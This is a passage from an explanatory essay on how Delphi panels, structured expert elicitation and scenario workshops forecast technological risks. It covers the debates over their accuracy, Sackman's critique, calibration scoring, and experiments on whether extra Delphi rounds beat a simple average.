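# The track record of Delphi panels and structured expert elicitation in forecasting technological risks

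## How Delphi panels, structured expert judgment and scenario workshops work

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting experts' judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes it as something to turn to when existing data and models cannot supply the information a decision needs. Organisers have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, how dangerous a volcano is, and how reliable a new kind of machine will be.

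A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In structured expert judgment, experts give probability ranges under a fixed protocol, and the organisers often also test them on questions with known answers. In a scenario workshop, participants work through one or more detailed stories of the future.

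### Delphi panels

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded in 1946 to work on US defence problems. Its staff soon tried to quantify questions for which nobody had a tested theory. McKiernan, in *Delphi Method*, traces the technique to a RAND project in the early 1950s on how best to use groups of experts. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

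In their first exercise, about ten years before they published it, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. According to Bernice Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968), the largest estimate in the first round was about 100 times the smallest. By the last round, it was about three times the smallest.

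*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) names three faults of committees: whoever talks most sways the result, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people bend towards the majority. Delphi uses anonymous questionnaires to weaken the dominant talker's influence, and organisers control what passes between members to limit irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer when all are lined up in order), so nobody has to give in for the group to have a result.

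In RAND's first long-range forecasting study, Gordon and Helmer (1964) ran six panels on subjects from automation to war, and 82 people answered at least one questionnaire. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* argued that governments already relied on intuition to plan ten to fifty years ahead, so that intuition might as well be collected systematically.

The science panel began by listing inventions that it thought were both needed and feasible within 50 years. One was chemical control over hereditary defects. In the next questionnaire, each panellist assigned probabilities to a series of future periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which that person thought the invention had an even chance of arriving. The median year was 1993. A quarter of the answers were 1982 or earlier, and a quarter were 2033 or later.

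The quartiles were half a century apart, too far to count as agreement, so the organisers sent the item to the panel again. They told members that they agreed it would happen but disagreed about when, made the wording more precise, and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to give a reason. The revised median was 2000, with quartiles of 1989 and 2015. In a further round, the organisers presented the majority view alongside the minority's argument that doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was still inaccessible, and so would first have to learn to grow one outside the womb. The panel's median then stayed at 2000, and its quartiles narrowed to 1990 and 2010.

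The exchange of reasons may not explain the narrowing. Gordon and Helmer had changed the wording between rounds, and the panel's membership had also shifted. They conjectured only that the clearer wording had helped. Another item gives further reason for caution. The panel's median date for wide, socially accepted use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and the last change came straight after panellists had read a minority argument that the drugs would take 50 years or more.

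Later versions kept this basic structure. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting people whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. In Brown's version, panellists also criticise one another's reasons before giving their final answers.

The quartiles in Delphi results show how much the panellists' estimates differed, but they are easily misread as probabilities. If the quartiles for an invention's arrival date are 1990 and 2010, that does not mean it has a 50% chance of arriving between those years. Every panellist could name 2000 while thinking that 1980 and 2040 were both quite possible, and both quartiles would then be 2000.

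### Structured expert judgment

In structured expert judgment, each expert states their own uncertainty about each unknown quantity, usually by giving its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes this format.

Suppose an expert is asked how many cases of an infection there will be next year, and she answers 200, 500 and 2,000. She is giving a 5% chance to fewer than 200 cases, 45% to between 200 and 500, 45% to between 500 and 2,000, and 5% to more than 2,000. Her 90% range is 200 to 2,000.

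In the best-known protocol, Cooke's Classical Model, experts also answer seed questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers but they do not. A formula converts their results into performance weights, which give experts whose ranges on the seed questions were accurate and reasonably narrow more influence on the combined answer. An alternative is to weight all experts equally. Both methods combine the answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach agreement.

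*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices (2019)* is a typical case. The facilitator built seed questions from past changes in food prices. Each expert then confidentially gave him a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate of the price change for each food category. These were forecasts of what would happen to prices if a specified Brexit scenario came about, not of how likely that scenario was.

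### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a shortened Delphi that borrows some of this. It grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

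1. Experts investigate the questions, clear up what they mean, and give private first answers.
2. They see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them, while a facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The analyst aggregates the second estimates, usually by taking a plain average.

The discussion is there to share evidence and expose misreadings. Consensus is not a goal.

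An expert estimating a quantity gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. For the probability of a single event, the expert gives only the lowest value, the highest value and a best guess, because few people can make sense of being asked how sure they are of a probability.

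Experts choose their own confidence level, so the analyst has to convert their answers to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives a lower bound of 80, an upper bound of 150 and a best guess of 100, and is 50% confident that the range contains the true value. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/50, which gives a range of 68 to 180. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they choose the level themselves than when they are asked directly for an 80% range. Experts who disagree with the adjusted range can change it in the second round.

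In their worked example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one answered 0.50 or less, but the remaining answer was so large that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. Surveyors later found 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which reports the wider reef study, describes a participant noticing during the discussion that an answer of 60 was a mistake and correcting it to 0.6. Such errors are easy to fix when people talk, though using the median would also have limited the outlier's effect without any discussion.

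IDEA can also be used to rank issues rather than make forecasts. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Performance Enhancement*, 33 participants used the same steps to score issues they had themselves proposed as novel, plausible and high-impact. Unlike an estimate of starfish, such scores cannot be checked against events.

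### Scenario workshops

In a scenario workshop, the organisers write, or help the participants write, a story about the future, such as one in which a new pathogen escapes or a rival state shuts down a power grid. The participants then work through it in stages. At each stage they say what they expect to happen next, what their own organisation would do and what it would lack. Some workshops run several contrasting stories side by side. The workshop usually produces a written account of consequences, weak points and possible responses.

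That account often includes no probability, partly because nobody asked for one. McKiernan matches the method to the type of uncertainty: risks can be forecast, upheavals that change the structure of a system call for expert opinion gathered through Delphi or a similar method, and the unknowable can only be imagined, with scenarios as an aid.

Another reason is that a vivid story is a chain of events, and each event lowers the chance of the whole. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous steps have happened, the full story has a chance of about 33%. Adding dates, names and places soon brings the figure close to zero. This is true of almost any detailed story, so the figure doesn't help anyone make a decision. Three or four contrasting stories also don't cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities need not add up to one.

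Researchers can quantify scenarios separately, after building them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first build scenarios of harm from AI systems, such as a type of cyberattack, and break each into steps. Experts then estimate the parts using the IDEA protocol. The risk is the frequency of attempts multiplied by the probability that every step succeeds and by the harm if they all do. For example, invented figures of 20 attempts a year, four steps that each succeed half the time, and $4 million of damage per success give 20 × 0.0625 × $4 million, or $5 million a year. A workshop could supply the list of steps, but the risk figure depends on the estimates.

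### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Similarly, a forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, and the truth falls inside only ten of them. She is overconfident, because she missed half the time when her ranges implied she would miss one time in ten. A flood wall built to the top of her ranges would be overtopped far more often than she had led the builders to expect. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, since a perfectly calibrated expert would miss ten or more only about seven times in a million if the questions were independent. Shorter tests give much weaker evidence. On ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would miss two or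 more about a quarter of the time.

Overconfidence of this kind is common. *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Brown, 1973) describes a RAND experiment in which the true answers tended to fall in the tails of people's stated distributions, as they had in other experiments. Experts are also overconfident in their own fields. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the Classical Model between 2006 and March 2015. According to *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), studies also tend to find that people do worse as the requested points of a distribution get more extreme, which is a problem for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

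Protocols measure informativeness, or how narrow an expert's ranges are, as well as calibration. Otherwise, an expert could score well by giving ranges so wide that they nearly always capture the truth but are useless.

The usual measure for a single-probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 over many resolved questions (those with known outcomes) is poor.

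Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and reports 0.8 can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 1 or hedges down to 0.6, she can expect 0.20, which is worse. A measure that gives honest reports the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule.

Squared-error scoring barely separates forecasters of rare events. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a tiny difference even though the forecasters disagree tenfold about the danger. Telling them apart would take a very large number of similar questions, unless a catastrophe occurred.

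### Dates, probabilities and agreement

Gordon and Helmer's panels produced two kinds of forecast that are easy to confuse. Some forecasts were dates. The forecast of the year 2000 for control of hereditary defects, for example, was the median of the years by which panellists gave the invention an even chance. The war panel instead estimated probabilities for fixed periods, with medians of 10% for another major war within 10 years and 25% within 25 years.

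A forecast that gives the probability of an event by a deadline can be given a Brier score when the deadline passes, while a forecast of the event's date is scored by its error in years. If the forecast date passes and the event still has not happened, only a minimum error is known, and it keeps growing. A single date does not contain enough information to be converted into a probability by a deadline. Two experts can both name 2000 as the year by which an invention has an even chance of arriving, while one gives it a 5% chance by 1985 and the other 40%. That difference matters to a government deciding in 1964 whether to prepare for the invention's arrival by 1985.

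Close agreement among panellists is also weak evidence that their answers are accurate. The atomic-bomb panel's estimates narrowed from a hundredfold spread to a threefold one, but nobody could say whether they had moved towards the right number. RAND could check the answers in a small 1964 test that used almanac questions. Bernice Brown reports that feedback in that test strengthened the consensus but didn't make the group more accurate than one that had received no feedback. In later experiments, Dalkey found that questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, but the correlation between spread and error across individual questions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

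Members of the 1964 population panel, for example, gave reasons such as medical advances for high estimates and the spread of birth control for low ones, and settled on about 8 billion people by 2100. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman puts the error at about 80 years, since the world already had 7.8 billion people when she wrote. The middle half of the panel's estimates lay entirely below the curve that Gordon and Helmer drew by extending past growth. Gordon and Helmer noticed this at the time and wondered in print whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two.

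## Five views on how far expert panels should be trusted

People who study expert panels disagree about what to conclude from a forecast that misses by 80 years. Some would blame the choice of panellists and others the method. A third group would say that nobody should have judged the forecast right or wrong.

### Tested experts as a source of data

Roger Cooke, who devised the Classical Model, thinks an expert's stated uncertainty can count as scientific data, provided someone checks it like any other measurement. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls validation "the cornerstone of science."

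Advocates of performance weighting test the hypothesis that each expert is well calibrated. The analyst compares the expert's stated percentiles with the true answers to the seed questions, then calculates how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Cooke (Resources, 2016) gives the example of an expert whose 90% ranges contain only two of ten true values. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about four times in ten million, so the analyst can reject the hypothesis and give her little or no weight, however eminent she is.

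On this view, a decision maker doesn't have to rely on experts' reputations. The method also works when data on the main question are scarce, because only the seed questions need known answers. Analysts have used it to study cast-iron gas pipes, sheep scab and air-traffic controllers' mistakes, and it supported decisions on the island of Montserrat during a long volcanic eruption. Cooke credits the testing with easing other scientists' suspicion of Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall's 2013 estimate of sea-level rise.

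Cooke and colleagues also try to shift the burden of proof onto people who use equal weights, which look like the modest default. They argue that anyone who uses equal weights assumes that differences between experts' scores are noise, caused by good days, bad days and the luck of the questions. They call this assumption the random expert hypothesis and say that its supporters rarely defend it with evidence. Their argument goes a little too far, because someone could believe that experts differ in skill and still prefer a plain average if ten seed questions measure the difference too poorly to be useful. Cooke and Abigail Colson have tried to answer this objection by testing the weights on questions that weren't used to set them.

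### Anonymous rounds where data are missing

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) sets out the case for using expert judgment that Delphi's founders, Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, made at RAND. They argued that the social sciences have few exact laws and instead have "quasi-laws", generalisations whose exceptions nobody can list in full. Somebody has to judge whether such a rule applies to the case at hand. In their view, experts are well placed to do this because they have a large store of background knowledge, most of which they have never put into words, so planners who want to use that knowledge have to ask them.

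Clayton (1997), in *Delphi*, a guide for educators, compares the usual ways of consulting experts. A single expert is too little to go on. Several experts who answer separately never hear the facts that might change their minds. A round table lets them hear each other, but it has the committee faults that Delphi was designed to avoid. Clayton also cites research on "risky shift", the tendency of groups to end up with more extreme views than their members held beforehand, and gives the example of the group that advised President Kennedy during the Bay of Pigs crisis. In a Delphi, panellists can learn from one another without a direct confrontation.

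Norman Dalkey, who ran many of RAND's experiments, thought the statistical summary had a further and probably more important merit in that it included every member's opinion. A panellist who still disagrees in the last round counts towards the result, whereas a committee's agreed statement may omit her view.

That argument is about fairness, and it could hold even if the extra rounds added no accuracy. But according to Khodyakov (2023), people often use expert consensus in place of empirical evidence when there is none. For that purpose, the answer has to be roughly right as well as fairly reached.

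### Foresight as an aid to planning

Kerstin Cuhls, who has managed foresight projects at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research since 1992, thinks accuracy is largely the wrong thing to ask about. She uses "foresight" to mean a structured debate about several possible futures that helps people choose between them. In *Shaping the Future* (2016), she calls it "nonsense" to evaluate the results directly as predictions.

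Her main example is Japan, where the government has surveyed experts by Delphi about every five years since 1969. The first surveys were supposed to give industry a shared long-term vision while the country caught up with richer economies. The institute that later ran them also valued them for making scientists think regularly and in detail about where their fields were going, bringing in knowledge from outside government, and letting people settle differences on paper without confrontation.

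After forecasters failed to foresee the oil shock of the 1970s, most other countries lost interest in such exercises. The Japanese organisers carried on, reasoning that if nobody could predict the future, it was all the more important to keep information up to date and to work towards the future they wanted.

Once people act on forecasts, hits and misses become hard to interpret. Cuhls reports that in 1972 Japanese ministries used Delphi results to tell companies to back the fax machine. If the fax then spread, the forecast had helped to bring that about. A government might also respond to a forecast by changing its priorities and withdrawing support from the technology, so that the forecast failed because the government had used it. Cuhls calls these self-destroying prophecies, and objects that a count of realised topics records them as errors. Buckley (1995), in *Delphi*, similarly recommends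 the method to library managers more for pooling preferences about what to do than for prediction.

This defence covers a missed forecast only if the organisers can show that somebody acted on it. It also replaces accuracy with another test, whether the exercise changed anyone's plans, and a programme can fail that test too. Cuhls mentions an evaluation of the Japanese work, given to the government's science council, in which one criticism was that policymakers did not know about the work. An official who builds a budget around a date from a foresight survey also needs that date to be about right, whatever the organisers intended.

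### Sackman's case against Delphi

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND and paid for by the US Air Force, attacked a method that RAND itself had invented. Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests. He considered a Delphi a questionnaire and saw no reason to exempt its users from the rules for questionnaires.

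His first complaint was about sampling. Organisers rarely said what population their panel represented, and they were tempted to pick acquaintances, who were easy to find and less likely to refuse. In the only study of dropouts he could find, the people who left had been more critical of the exercise than those who stayed, so the final consensus left out the views of some sceptics.

Sackman also printed a colleague's memo about a *New Yorker* article. The article described a panel that was to help the US workplace-safety agency set a limit for airborne asbestos. According to the article, only one member of the health panel, a Dr Selikoff, had no consulting or funding ties to the asbestos industry. Selikoff asked why anyone was guessing at the effects when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already measured them.

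Sackman also doubted that there were any real experts on long-range social change. In a Canadian study of future communications services in the home, 25 housewives and 26 specialists gave much the same forecasts. His own graduate students put Gordon and Helmer's automation and science items in an order that correlated at about 0.70 with the RAND panel's, though he admitted that this was an informal classroom exercise some six years later. Similar answers don't show that the specialists were wrong, since both groups could have been right. An older study he cites did check accuracy. Among its 26 participants, the better-informed half got 56% of short-term predictions right and the other half got 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

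If lay people would have said the same, calling the panel "expert" adds only authority. Sackman thought this authority did harm, because nobody is accountable for the result. The organiser only reports what the experts said, the experts are anonymous, and the official who uses the forecast can claim to have followed the best advice available.

Sackman was especially scathing about the questions. Asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace, a panellist thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, one thinking of radio the 1920s, and one thinking of computers in every home across the industrialised world some time after 2000. Sackman compared such items to inkblots, in which people see whatever they bring with them. He also timed himself as a panellist and finished a 207-item questionnaire in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds per item. He rejected the idea of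 asking another panel years later whether such a forecast had come true, because that would only compare one set of opinions with another.

Sackman's last main criticism was that Delphi produces an artificial consensus. He pointed to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light. The light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. When people heard one another's estimates of how far it had moved, their answers converged within a few rounds, although it had not moved. Sackman thought that showing panellists the group's median made their estimates converge in the same way.

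He added a 1938 study by Douglas McGregor, who asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. Of those who saw the true past figures, 83% predicted between 30,000 and 40,000, while 76% of those who saw figures five times too large predicted between 150,000 and 200,000. The study is only a loose parallel with Delphi, and Sherif's experiment is a closer one. McGregor's subjects sensibly used what looked like hard data, whereas a Delphi panellist sees only what other panellists think.

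Sackman wanted governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. He recommended instead properly sampled surveys, open argument between opposed groups, and engineering forecasts based on measured performance and explicit assumptions. He was more careful about the evidence than his tone suggests, describing the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven". His report gives good reasons not to trust Delphi but weaker reasons to expect another method to do better, because he did not systematically compare Delphi with alternatives such as simulation or trend extrapolation.

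The replies filled a 1975 issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Helmer, whom OBrien quotes, called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, though he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that it needed more research. Another commentator, Twiss, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that nobody could dismiss them entirely, because RAND had published them.

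Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphis had been badly run, but warned against confusing bad applications with the method. This is a fair answer to complaints about sampling and vague questions, which a careful organiser can fix. It is less convincing on consensus, because showing panellists the group's answer is essential to the method. Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a last resort for very complex problems that no adequate model covers, and said its value lay in making participants think harder about the issues. If so, Delphi belongs with Cuhls's foresight exercises, and its dates and probabilities deserve no special trust.

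### Measured forecasting records

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is also suspicious of credentials, but he would keep asking people for forecasts and score their accuracy. The organiser writes questions precise enough that anyone can later tell whether the event happened. Forecasters give probabilities, the organiser calculates their Brier scores, and once enough questions have resolved, the organiser gives the most weight to the people with the best records. This system largely avoids vague wording and unaccountable panellists, two of Sackman's main complaints.

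Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used this approach in the IARPA tournament, which it won. According to Cooke's article in Resources, the team drew on more than 3,000 people and selected the top 2%, about 60, as superforecasters.

People without special knowledge of a subject might do well because forecasting is partly a general skill, which includes looking up base rates and changing one's mind by the right amount when news arrives. Another possible reason is that superforecasters, unlike specialists, have no field to promote. Sackman cites a Delphi on multinational computer systems whose organisers admitted that their 56 eminent panellists probably leaned towards promoting the importance of such systems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, puts the same questions about catastrophic risks to superforecasters and subject specialists.

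Cooke and Tetlock agree that measuring performance is useful, but they measure different things. A typical Classical Model study asks about ten carefully chosen specialists to estimate quantities for a numerical model, while Tetlock's forecasters give probabilities for newsworthy events. Cooke wants experts tested on questions from the field being studied, whereas a superforecaster's record may come from elections and wars even when the topic is viruses. But Cooke cannot recruit 3,000 volcanologists and follow them for years, so he has to judge his experts on far fewer answers. He also objects to the Brier score because it combines calibration and informativeness in one number.

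### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what panels are for, and no track record will settle it. The rest turns on matters of fact.

One disagreement is over whether extra rounds make a panel more accurate. Dalkey's case for them depends on panellists moving towards the truth when they see the group's answer and the reasons behind it. Sackman expected panellists to move towards the median, wherever it happened to be. Panellists would converge in either case, so a useful test has to compare the final answer with a plain average of the first-round answers, on questions whose answers are known. *Delphi* (1991), a review of the research, raises the related question of whether the method reduces "process loss", the damage to a group's judgment caused by the way its members interact.

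Cooke's and Tetlock's views both depend on people who score well on one set of questions also scoring well on the next. Otherwise, weighting experts by their scores only rewards luck. The similarity of the two sets also matters. Experts' accuracy in predicting next year's food prices might indicate how well they will predict prices the year after, but not how well they will predict the effects of a new technology.

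Accuracy is even harder to assess for long-range forecasts and rare events, because it can take decades to learn whether each forecast was right. Nearly all measurements of forecasting skill therefore come from short-term questions about fairly ordinary events. Governments most want panels to forecast distant or catastrophic events, for which there is the least evidence about accuracy.

Helmer and Rescher's argument depends on specialists having background knowledge that improves their forecasts, but early comparisons with lay people gave this assumption little support. O'Brien found one exception, an experiment in which expert groups drew up much better health plans than consumers did. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. Whether to ask experts or lay people may well depend on the question, since a volcanologist judging a volcano she has monitored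 for years is in a different position from a sociologist predicting when the family will decline.

Finally, whether a weak estimate is better for decisions than none depends on what the people in charge would have done without it, and on whether having it stops them from looking for something better. Helmer thought that anyone choosing between policies has to forecast their effects somehow, so the alternative to a panel is often one official's hunch. But in the asbestos case, the alternative was to use mortality data that already existed.

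## Whether Delphi rounds improve on a simple average

An organiser could stop after a Delphi panel's first round and average the answers, which would be cheaper and would avoid the artificial consensus that Sackman complained about. The later rounds improve accuracy only if they produce forecasts closer to the actual outcome than that average.

### RAND's experiments with students

In 1968, Dalkey ran experiments at RAND to test whether Delphi rounds improve on a simple average. He paid students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate figures they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. A group of 11 to 30 people typically answered 20 such questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and then answered again. About half of the experiments had a separate control group. In the others, he compared the group's later answers with its first ones.

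After feedback, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80. It therefore improved in 64% of the cases where it changed, and none of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. But the gains were small. Dalkey called them "not particularly impressive", and the students' answers converged much more than they improved.

People might improve on their first answers simply by thinking again, so one researcher had two groups answer a second time before giving them feedback on the group's answers. Without feedback, the first group did better on 9 questions and worse on 9. With feedback, it did better on 6 and worse on 6. The second group did better on 4 and worse on 7 without feedback, then better on 9 and worse on 5 with it. This is weak evidence that feedback helps more than rethinking alone.

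Dalkey also compared Delphi with open meetings. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of 20 questions by anonymous questionnaire and half in face-to-face discussion. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 questions and the meetings on 7. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Dalkey cites a more lopsided result from a study by Campbell, in which students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups did better on 13 and worse on 2, but the comparison groups could use any method they liked, so this result doesn't compare Delphi with an average of first answers.

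### Later comparisons

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments that other researchers had run by then.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Tied | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical average of separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

If Delphi made no difference, 14 studies with a winner would split 12 to 2, or more unevenly, only about 1% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for Delphi's 12-to-2 record against averages, although researchers may have left some unfavourable results unpublished. Its 5-to-1 record against meetings could easily be luck, since six coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time. Counting wins also doesn't measure their size. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways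 of running a group.

Graefe, in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, had 227 people answer ten factual questions, with 11 groups for each method. He found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. Delphi did as well as meetings on eight questions and better on two. But group members did not hold different pieces of the answer, so they had less to gain from any exchange.

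*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* tested four techniques, including Delphi, with established work groups making real sales forecasts, which is closer to how organisations use panels. All four beat the average of the members' own earlier forecasts, which were biased. The largest gains came from Delphi's first round and from adopting the forecast of whichever member the group judged most accurate, so extra rounds can't explain much of the improvement.

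### The theory of errors

Dalkey explained the gains he did find by dividing panellists into "holdouts", who keep their first answer after seeing the group's, and "swingers", who change theirs. If the holdouts are better informed, they stay near the truth while the swingers move towards the group's answer, and the average improves. Later researchers developed this explanation into the "theory of errors".

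Suppose the truth is 100. Two well-informed panellists answer 95 and 105, and three others answer 40, 50 and 60, so the average is 70. In the next round, the informed pair keep their answers and the others move halfway to 70, giving 55, 60 and 65. The average rises to 76, even though the three moved towards a number that was too low. The average would have stayed at 70 if all five had moved halfway to it, and would have fallen to 64 if only the informed pair had done so.

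The theory depends on less accurate panellists changing their estimates while more accurate ones hold firm. In Dalkey's data, those who held firm tended to have been more accurate in the first round than those who changed their estimates. But the students who rated themselves most confident or competent were no more accurate than the whole group. If confidence is what makes people hold firm, an organiser can't count on the more accurate people doing so.

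He also found that people changed their answers more the further they were from the group's median and the further they were from the truth. The "pull of the median" was much stronger. He concluded that the students had converged too much, because the group's error had fallen proportionally less than the spread of its answers.

Panelists who move towards the majority make the panel more accurate only if the majority is nearer the truth than they are. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is diverse and the procedure protects minority views.

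### How a panel can agree more and do worse

Suppose again that the truth is 100. Five panellists first answer 40, 60, 70, 80 and 150, which average 80. After seeing one another's answers, they revise their own to 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Four of the five are now closer to the truth and the other has stayed at 80, but the average has dropped to 75.

This happens because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The panellist who said 150 was far too high, but everyone else was too low, so her error offset much of theirs. Once she moved to 85, all five were too low, so their errors no longer cancelled.

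An identity gives the exact relationship:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

The average squared error measures how far individual panellists are from the truth, and the variance measures how far they are from their own average. Each person's error equals the error of the average plus that person's difference from the average. Squaring these errors and taking their mean gives the identity, because the differences from an average sum to zero and so the cross term vanishes.

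| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 75 |
| Average squared error | 1,800 | 675 |
| Variance | 1,400 | 50 |
| Squared error of the average | 400 | 625 |

Another Delphi round improves the average only if the mean squared error of the individual estimates falls by more than their variance. Here the error fell by 1,125 and the variance by 1,350, so the squared error of the average rose by 225.

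The choice of summary also matters, because the identity holds for averages but not medians. The panel's median rose from 70 to 75, so an organiser who reported medians, as RAND did, would have recorded an improvement from the same ten answers.

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) gave students 16 factual questions and let some of them discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten. After discussion, individual students gave significantly better estimates on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. But discussion also narrowed the spread of estimates on 13 or 14 questions, depending on how the experimenters paid the students. A narrower spread can reduce individual errors without making the average more accurate, so the individual gains don't show that the groups' averages improved.

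Gürçay and colleagues were responding to a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and others, who asked people to estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Over five rounds, groups whose members saw one another's estimates were no more accurate than groups whose members did not. One possible explanation was that participants saw the estimates without the reasons behind them.

### What reasons add, and what dropout does

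A panellist can see from the group's median that her answer is unusual, and the other panellists' reasons can help her see whether she has overlooked something or they have.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much it helps to share the reasons behind estimates. Dalkey asked students with outlying answers to explain them, showed the explanations to the group, and found no gain over a control group. The explanations were only further opinions, though, and he noted that nobody had tested feeding back hard information. A 1974 study by Best, cited by Gürçay and colleagues, found that a Delphi group given both numbers and reasons was more accurate than one given only numbers.

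*The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) compared people who answered again without feedback with people who saw the group's numbers and people who saw others' reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes were more likely to be towards the truth. The theory of errors depends on this pattern, since a good argument should move people who are wrong more than people who are right.

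A larger experiment was less encouraging. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people recruited online for ten short-term yes-or-no forecasts. The experimenters then showed each participant twice as many opposing answers as supporting ones, whatever the participant had answered, and gave a reason with each. Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and changes for the worse roughly cancelled changes for the better. The design may have made improvement harder to find, because the majority always opposed the participant and its size therefore gave no information about who was right. The size of the majority on a real panel usually gives some.

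Showing panellists each other's reasons can also reduce agreement. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran an experiment inside a real Delphi with experts. On one part of the questionnaire, agreement fell among those who saw only reasons. That might be a good sign for accuracy if people had stopped copying the median, though an organiser who wants consensus would see it as a failure. The study measured agreement and dropout, so it can't show whether accuracy improved. Meijering and Tobi (2018) also found that experts changed their opinions more often when the feedback left out their own first ratings.

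Dropout can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. If the panellist who said 150 had left after the first round, the other four answers would have averaged 62.5 instead of 80, with a much smaller spread. Sackman found only one study of dropouts, but *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, cites more recent research showing that people with dissenting views are more likely to leave when many panellists drop out. In Meijering and Tobi's 2016 experiment, more experts left when they saw statistics as well as reasons than when they saw reasons alone. An organiser can check for the problem by comparing the first answers of those who left with those of the panellists who stayed.

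### From students to specialists

Almanac questions are convenient because the experimenter can score them the same day. Dalkey thought they resembled forecasts because people had to estimate a figure they didn't know from related knowledge, but he warned against applying his results directly to experts.

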